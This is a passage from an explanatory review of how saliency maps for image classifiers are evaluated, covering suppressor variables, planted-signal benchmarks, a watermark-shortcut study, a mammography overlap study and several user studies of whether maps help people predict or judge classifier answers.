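In addition, association with the label is a property of the data and doesn't depend on the classifier. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) compared the two definitions on a similar example, where the features that influence the model are {1, 2} and those associated with the label are {1}. They chose the second definition, which they could state exactly for any dataset, and did not attempt an exact version of the first for complex models. But replacing the classifier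 with one that ignores x1 leaves the second set unchanged. One can therefore use that set to identify some marks as misleading about the label, but not to tell whether a map describes a particular classifier.

Pattern does depend on the classifier, because it uses the score in place of the label. For a classifier that computes just x1, the covariances give the map (2, 0.8), which marks x2 even though the classifier ignores it. Pattern leaves x2 blank for a different classifier that does use it. Both maps correctly show how the score varies with each feature across the data, but not which features the classifier uses. The map (2, 0.8) also breaks the association rule, so Pattern satisfies the rule only under certain conditions on the classifier.

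The two sides are defining relevance to different things, and a pixel can have either kind without the other:

| | Editing it changes the score | Editing it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the label | the source tag, for the older horse classifier | the unread one of two matching pixels |
| Not associated with the label | a suppressor | a speck of noise that the classifier ignores |

Which kind of pixel matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs, or a tester looking for ways to fool the classifier, needs the pixels that affect the score. A scientist looking for new signs of a disease needs the pixels associated with the label. Someone auditing a hiring model needs both, and an account of how the model uses the feature.

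Neither kind is enough for someone who wants to change the outcome itself. Treating a symptom may lower a classifier's score for a disease without curing it. Association also can't distinguish a real sign of disease from a hospital's marking that happens to appear on the same scans.

Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation serves every purpose, and that a developer may want to know which features the model uses. Their rule is convincing as a condition for drawing conclusions about the label, but it is too strict as a condition on every relevance map, because a map that marks x2 is correct about what the classifier uses.

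### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark around suppressors. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes (shapes made of four squares) on a background. There are four tasks:

- A T near the top left means one class, and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- The shapes are in the same places, but they change the contrast of the background instead of being added to it.
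- The shapes can appear anywhere and in four orientations.
- Both shapes are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background. One class has two shapes of the same kind, light or dark, and the other has one of each.

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so the pixels around a shape become suppressors for those inside it.

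Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on three types of classifier, and no method was best overall. Most maps matched the planted shapes less well when the noise was smooth. With that noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and on the light-and-dark task.

They attribute the drop to the methods' failure to tell suppressors from informative pixels. But if the networks used the surrounding pixels to cancel noise, part of the drop occurred because the maps correctly marked pixels the networks used. The edge detector's success also shows that a method can score well on the test by finding the shapes, whether or not it reflects the classifier.

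The light-and-dark task is also a problem for the association rule. Each pixel in the T or the L is equally likely to be light or dark in both classes, so by itself it is independent of the label. If the rule were applied to one pixel at a time, no pixel could be marked as important, even though the two shapes together determine the class. *XAI-TRIS* still counts the shapes as important, because its wording also admits features associated with the label "by construction".

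Widening the definition to cover any pixel that adds information once other pixels are known would also include the suppressor x2, which adds information once x1 is known. In some cases, no statistical rule can separate a suppressor from a pixel that carries part of the signal. Suppose x2 is 1 or −1 at random and x1 = y·x2. One can describe x2 as noise that scrambles x1, or x1 and x2 as two halves of a signal, like the two tetrominoes. Both descriptions fit exactly the same data, so only someone who knows how the images were made can choose between them.

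### Extending Pattern to curved classifiers

Pattern assumes a linear classifier. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended it with PatternLocal in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. PatternLocal fits a linear model around one image, as LIME does, then measures how each feature varies with that model's output across similar training images. It uses the output rather than the true label because using the label would "explain the task, not the model".

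Their example has three features, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where s1, s2 and d are independent. The label depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of

(x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3)

which equals s1·s2. For s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), so it marks the suppressor x3. PatternLocal gives a multiple of (1, 2, 0).

The suppressor's zero relevance depends on the correlations in the whole dataset. If the method gives weight only to images very close to the one being explained, the features are almost uncorrelated within that neighbourhood, and the method assigns relevance to the suppressor again. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to capture the correlations but narrow enough for a linear model to fit.

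On the tetromino benchmark, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the moving shapes and the light-and-dark task, but edge detectors matched or beat it on moving shapes with smooth noise. Edge detectors lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method to match the planted answer on a separate set of images. This makes the comparison fair, but someone explaining a classifier of real photographs has no planted answer to tune against.

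### Checking that the network uses what was planted

A network may use only some of the pixels known to be informative. In the first tetromino task, a network could classify every image correctly by detecting whether there is a T at the top left, without using the bottom right. The known informative pixels include both places, so a faithful map of this network would miss half of them.

One remedy is a lenient score such as mass accuracy, which penalises relevance outside the planted pixels but not the omission of some of them. The tetromino benchmark also uses a similar score. This avoids penalising a correct map when the network uses only some of the planted pixels. It doesn't help if the network also uses suppressors, because relevance correctly assigned to them still counts as an error.

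Another remedy is to choose tasks that the network can solve only by using one region of the image. In the scenes with coloured shapes, only the object shows its colour, so Arras and colleagues repeated their test with colour questions alone. For the three best methods, mass accuracy rose by at most 0.02, which suggests that the network also relied on the target object when answering other questions. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the same maps that the benchmark is supposed to judge.

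Changing the data gives stronger evidence. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. They then tested every network on all three versions. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance (in percent) that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture:

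| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: half of each | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first network relied on the watermark, since its result fell by 13 points when the watermark became uninformative. The second network's results hardly changed.

The maps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues measured the relevance of the watermarked area relative to the average for the whole image, in maps from five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. For all three kinds of network, the ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent. The networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most relevance. Between the first two kinds of network, whether the watermark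 had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the ratio.

The way the program stored brightness also affected the relevance maps. When white was stored as 0 and black as 1, instead of the reverse, the pictures looked the same and new networks did about as well. But two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less relevance when the bright watermark was present than when it was absent. Methods that multiply by the input probably behave this way because they amplify pixels with large values.

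Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous each part of the image is. Some of the relevance may still be faithful. The second network may detect the watermark to subtract it, and the third may react to edges it was not trained on, since its results also fell slightly when watermarks appeared. A more direct check would compare each network's score for the same photograph with and without the watermark, and test whether the maps follow the difference. Even so, the maps look so similar for these networks that they are a poor way to find out which one relies on a shortcut.

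The result also suggests that a map might mark the source tag in the horse example merely because the tag is conspicuous. That can't be the whole explanation, since the deep network's map didn't mark the tag. Cutting the tag out gave firmer evidence that the other classifier relied on it.

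## Testing maps with people

Researchers can remove pixels, retrain networks and plant watermarks without anyone reading the resulting maps. But people read maps for a purpose, such as deciding whether to believe a diagnosis, and researchers test how well maps serve people in four main ways:

- Rating: people say how convincing, satisfying or trustworthy a map seems. This measures their opinion of it.
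- Overlap: people draw a box or outline around the object, and a program measures how much of the map falls inside. This measures plausibility.
- Forward simulation: people use maps to predict what the classifier will answer. This measures what they have learned about the classifier.
- Joint performance: people see the classifier's answer, usually with a map, and then make their own decision. This measures how well the person and the classifier do together.

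One map can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. The map that marked the source tag for the older horse classifier would get poor ratings and wouldn't overlap with the horse. But someone who had seen a few such maps could predict that the classifier would label a picture of a Ferrari as a horse if it had a source tag. The guided backpropagation map of the junco would probably do well on ratings and overlap. But it hardly depends on the network's weights, so it can't show people much about what the network has learned.

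### Overlap with regions people drew

The pointing game counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies inside the region that a person drew. Intersection over union divides the overlap between the marked and drawn regions by the total area they cover. The energy pointing game measures the share of relevance inside the drawn region, like the mass accuracy that Arras and colleagues used for coloured shapes. But the background of an ordinary photograph, unlike the background in those images, may be useful to the classifier.

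*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists treating human explanations as the correct answer as one of the logic traps in testing maps. One of its examples is a set of heatmaps for the words "used to be my favorite" in a Yelp review. A reader knows which words make the phrase negative, but a classifier may label it negative based on other words.

An overlap score also needs a baseline. If the object fills 60% of a photograph, a random point scores a hit 60% of the time. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, November 2026) shows how to make such comparisons. The study tested whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a lesion. It used 1,345 mammograms with malignant lesions that radiologists had outlined. Three networks scored each image for malignancy, and Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion were used to explain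 the scores.

A map scored a hit if its peak lay within 5 mm of the lesion. The chance level is the area of this zone divided by the area of the breast. Jaheen also measured

energy lift = log₂ (relevance per pixel in the lesion / relevance per pixel in the rest of the breast)

with a small correction that keeps the ratio finite. For example, if a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 10% of the relevance, it has 5 times the average relevance per pixel, and the rest of the breast has 0.92 times the average. The lift is log₂(5.4), or about 2.4. A map that spreads its relevance evenly scores 0, whatever the size of the lesion.

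Grad-CAM's peaks hit 58% of the lesions in non-dense breasts but only 44% in dense ones, although a random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts. The energy lift was also lower in dense breasts, by 0.86 for Grad-CAM, 0.62 for integrated gradients and 1.27 for occlusion. Much of this gap arose because dense breasts had more calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, and the three methods together did worse on these than on solid lumps. After adjustment for such differences, only occlusion had a significant gap in the main test, and most of it came from one of the three networks.

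Two controls help show where the unadjusted gaps came from. One is a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a slightly blurred one, which leaves small bright spots that stand out from their surroundings. Its energy lift was 0.44 lower in dense breasts, so a gap can arise merely because lesions there are harder to see. All three methods had larger gaps, but after correction for the number of tests, the difference from this control was significant only for occlusion.

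The other control replaces all the networks' learned weights with random ones. The gap then disappeared for Grad-CAM, and also for integrated gradients on the one network where Jaheen tried it, so these gaps depend on what the networks had learned.

Jaheen also filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the score with the drop after filling in same-shaped areas elsewhere. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts. A map that misses the lesion may therefore be a correct map of a network that hardly uses it, and the overlap score alone can't show this. All the mammograms came from one collection of digitised films. Each contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the results don't cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

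### Deciding whether the classifier is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured how well people and the classifier ResNet-34 performed together on ImageNet and on photographs of dog breeds. They showed 320 people photographs with ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some people also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. One type of heatmap came from a program that marks whichever object stands out, without using ResNet-34.

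On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and the confidence reached 84.8%, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. However, people who saw the heatmap made without using the classifier also did better than the simple rule. Across the whole ImageNet test, which included many difficult photographs and some altered to fool the network, people were right 72.1% of the time with that heatmap, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no heatmap. People who saw similar photographs did best, at 76.1%. Heatmaps may therefore have helped on ordinary photographs by drawing attention to the object, which requires no information about the classifier.

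For ordinary photographs of dogs, the simple rule was right 81.1% of the time. People were right less often than the rule when they saw only the classifier's confidence, and also when they were shown heatmaps. When they were shown similar photographs, they were right 82.9% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether overlap scores predict how much a map helps. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, intersection over union had a correlation of 0.22 with people's accuracy, and the pointing game's correlation was no stronger. For the other combinations of method and collection, the correlations were close to zero. Results from a separate, very small test with 11 machine-learning researchers also favoured similar photographs over Grad-CAM. The study provides little evidence about gradient maps, integrated gradients or SHAP, because Nguyen and colleagues dropped them after a pilot study in which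 the maps seemed too noisy to be useful.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared how much people believe an explanation with how well they can use it. It reports 19 studies with 50 people each, and many of the studies used bird species that few people can identify. In one task, people saw one of the classifier's answers with its explanation and said how confident they were that the answer was right. When the explanations came from Grad-CAM, people believed 72.4% of the right answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

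In another task, people saw four possible answers for one bird, each with its own map but no species name, and chose the one they thought was right. Guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues also asked which answer the network had chosen. People were right 69.2% of the time when the network was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. The maps therefore gave people some idea of the network's answer, but almost no help in finding the right answer when the network was wrong.

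People still valued the explanations. On average, a classifier without explanations had to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

Kim and colleagues also tested methods that compare parts of an image with stored example patches. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asks people to grade vague qualities on a fine scale, which is unreliable, and that it hides numbers those methods use. The objection matters less for the Grad-CAM results above, especially those where people chose one of four answers. The participants were online workers with little knowledge of machine learning, and none had to rely on the classifier in their own work, which limits the results more generally.

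### Learning to predict the classifier

A person can do well on a joint task by recognising the object and ignoring the map. Forward simulation reduces this problem by asking people to predict the classifier's answer, even when it is wrong. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people for three such experiments. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, and in most groups with maps too, and then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images had no maps because a map can give the answer away. For example, a method that marked the left half of every image classified as "wolf" and the right half of every image classified as "husky" would allow perfect predictions without explaining anything.

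The score for a method is

utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

averaged over the three rounds, so 1 means that the maps made no difference. In the first experiment, a network told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network assigned leaves to one of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used two kinds of fox that an ImageNet network often confused. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the answers shown were wrong, so someone who recognised every animal but knew nothing about the network would score 50%. The control was a map of whatever stands out in the image, computed without the network.

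| Maps seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. For leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude from the control that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but in the leaf experiment the control group did slightly better than the group without maps.

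They suggest that maps fail on the foxes because a map shows which regions the network uses but not which features it responds to there. Snow and grass look different, so a map that marks the background reveals the rule. If a map marks the ears of both foxes, people still can't tell whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, utility was lower when the regions that a method marked looked alike in the two classes. Scores on the deletion test didn't predict utility, and some of the methods that did best on that test were among the least useful. With six methods and three experiments, each of these comparisons rests on only 18 points, and the foxes account for much of the pattern.

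Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that maps can help but often make no difference or even do harm. Maps helped more often in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image. They usually helped in tasks about the AI only when its prediction was wrong, and in tasks about the image only when the prediction was right.

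### Three kinds of evaluation, three verdicts

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) evaluated the same maps with ratings, tests of ability and mathematical metrics. Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with maps, then estimated how often ResNet-50 classified that class correctly and predicted which of six other photographs it would get right.

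| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Relevance inside the drawn box | 39% | 44% | 41% |

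Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. People estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. For single photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not significantly better than guided backpropagation, and even with Grad-CAM people did only somewhat better than the 50% error rate of random guessing. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical metrics.

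Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may therefore suit audits and other uses where faithfulness matters most. That advice is hard to accept because the method's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. As with Binder and colleagues' blurring test, a method may score well just by tracing outlines.

Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from how the maps were displayed. Participants saw Grad-CAM maps over the photograph, LIME maps over a faint copy of it, and guided backpropagation maps alone, although the original photograph always appeared directly above the map.

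Kares and colleagues also looked for metrics that predict how well people do. Only deletion and the share of relevance inside the box were linked to better estimates in some groups and to worse estimates in none. Estimates tended to be better with maps that changed more when the image changed slightly, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. These links are weak evidence because they depend on 12 classes. The statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between classes, so a few classes with unusual accuracy could have produced the links.

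### Maps with a known amount of error

Grad-CAM and LIME differ in detail, smoothness and colour as well as in faithfulness, so comparing them can't show how much faithfulness itself matters to people. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, therefore varied only the correctness of the explanation. They used time series, shown as jagged curves, instead of images, because people can often guess the answer from a photograph whatever the map marks, but have no such intuition about an abstract curve.

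Each curve had 200 points, and an added peak or valley covered 30 of them. A simulated AI answered "A" for a peak and "B" for a valley. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the one that determined the AI's answer. The heatmap showed only where to look, so people had to work out the rule themselves.

Baer and colleagues assigned 200 people to four groups. In one group, the highlighted region matched the true one completely. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it matched. At 70%, the shift was only nine points. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Unlike Colin and colleagues, the researchers also showed the heatmap during the test. This did not reveal the answer, because the location of the feature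 was unrelated to it.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, but it fell no further at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 percentage points and a plausible range from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point rise. This is unfortunate because Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real explanation methods.

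They see signs of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. A simpler explanation for the lack of a further fall is that scores had almost no room left to drop, since guessing gives 50% and people already scored 54.4% with the 70% heatmaps. In an easier task, the difference between 70% and 55% might well matter.

Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, but many of the others stayed near chance, so even a fully correct explanation was of little use to them. Only 12 of the 23 who predicted well could describe the rule. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% of the answers right.

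Participants' ratings were a poor guide to what they had learned. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, predictions were barely better than guessing, yet 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were fully correct. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then only modestly.

The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the 70% heatmaps were useless or misleading. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so a correct heatmap showed both what the AI used and what mattered for the task. These differ when a classifier relies on a source tag.

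### What people have to know already

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a formal argument about when explanations can help. They distinguish three things a person may try to judge about an image: the true answer, the classifier's answer, and whether the two differ. The argument has three main assumptions:

1. The explanation comes from the classifier alone and contains no separate information about the true answer.
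2. The classifier's answer is the best guess at the truth that anyone could extract from the classifier for that image.
3. The person has no intuitions about the task, such as where tumours usually grow, but makes perfect use of whatever information is available.

An explanation can help the person predict the classifier's answer when that answer is hidden, because the explanation and the answer come from the same classifier. When the answer is visible, the explanation can't help the person judge the true answer or spot an error. It depends only on the image and the classifier, so given these two, it is statistically independent of the true answer. By the second assumption, the person's best guess at the truth is then the classifier's answer, with or without an explanation. A person without intuitions can therefore never do better together with the classifier than the classifier does alone.

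Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and sees a program sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the program links this string to the sports category, but can't tell whether the link makes sense. People looking at the map of the source tag can see that the classifier used the tag, and they can tell that this is a bad reason because they know that a line of text doesn't make an animal a horse.

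The argument applies to tasks where people don't know the true answer. When they do know it, as with everyday objects, they can spot an error without an explanation by comparing the classifier's answer with their own. An explanation may still help them understand why the error occurred and where to expect others.

The results with dog photographs fit the argument. Most participants knew little about dog breeds, and neither heatmaps nor confidence scores helped them do better than the simple rule. The similar photographs did. They don't satisfy the first assumption, because they are training images with known labels and so carry information about the truth. The bird results also fit, since the maps helped people guess the network's answer much more than they helped them find its mistakes.

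The second assumption is the most questionable. A network's internal activity may contain signs of an error that its answer doesn't reflect. Even if the answer is always the best guess, some guesses are more likely to be right than others. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time when its map is concentrated and 60% of the time when it is scattered. The classifier's answer is the best guess either way, but a doctor who learned this pattern from past cases could ask for a second opinion when the map is scattered, without any intuition about the images. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend adding facts about errors to the explanation, such as how accurate the classifier is when it relies on a certain feature.

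One experiment tested how people's intuitions affect their agreement with a classifier. The 242 participants used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A simulated classifier gave its own prediction and highlighted the feature it had supposedly used. One group saw the real names of the features, and the other saw only "feature A" and "feature B". People agreed with the classifier 70.6% of the time when the names were hidden and 54.3% when they were visible. The size of this difference depends on the design, because half of the classifier's predictions went against the usual expectation that education matters more than age and that both raise income.

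The more informative comparison kept the predictions the same and changed only the highlighted feature. Among the 70 people who held the usual expectation, agreement with the predictions was 90.7% when the classifier highlighted education and 83.6% when it highlighted age. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly validate their theorems. Because it measured agreement, it shows that people accept an answer more readily when the explanation matches their views, but not that they judge it better.

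### Does a map have to be useful?

Colin and colleagues want to judge explanations by what people can do with them. They point out that a full list of a network's parameters is completely faithful and contains everything needed to predict its answers, yet nobody could understand it. On this view, a map that nobody can use is not an explanation, so a definition of a good map has to take the user into account. Kim and colleagues likewise call interpretability a fundamentally human-centred concept that needs human-centred tests.

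The opposing worry is that people approve of a map because it matches what they already think. The experiments support this. People believed two thirds of the wrong answers about birds when the answers came with a Grad-CAM map, and changing "age" to "education" made them more willing to accept the same prediction. If researchers selected methods by approval, they would get maps that mark the horse even when the classifier uses something else.

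However, approval differs from usefulness, and the worry applies mainly to ratings and overlap. Forward simulation can penalise a map that matches the viewer's expectations. In the husky experiment, a map that always marked the animal would have pleased people but led them to predict the classifier's answers incorrectly. Colin and colleagues make this point, and chose their measure partly to avoid confirmation bias.

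Usefulness is a poor criterion for defining relevance because it depends on the person, the task and the display as well as on the map. Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and the least useful for foxes, although it computes the same quantity for both. If relevance depended on usefulness, the pixels that Grad-CAM marks would be relevant in one experiment and not in the other because of what participants could learn from them. Fully correct heatmaps would also have been good explanations for some of Baer and colleagues' participants and bad ones for others.

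A map can also be useful without describing the classifier, as the heatmap of conspicuous objects may have been for ordinary photographs. If a classifier relies on scattered pixels that mean nothing to people, as in Carter and colleagues' experiments, a faithful map of those pixels won't help anyone predict its next answer. But the map would still reveal how the classifier works, which a hospital using it would want to know.

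The argument for judging maps by their usefulness is stronger when someone has to choose between maps that are all faithful. A radiologist and an engineer may need different maps, and no calculation on the classifier can show which map each person will understand. Forward simulation can test this before anyone relies on the maps, provided that the participants resemble the intended users, some of the classifier's answers are wrong, and one group sees a map made without the classifier.
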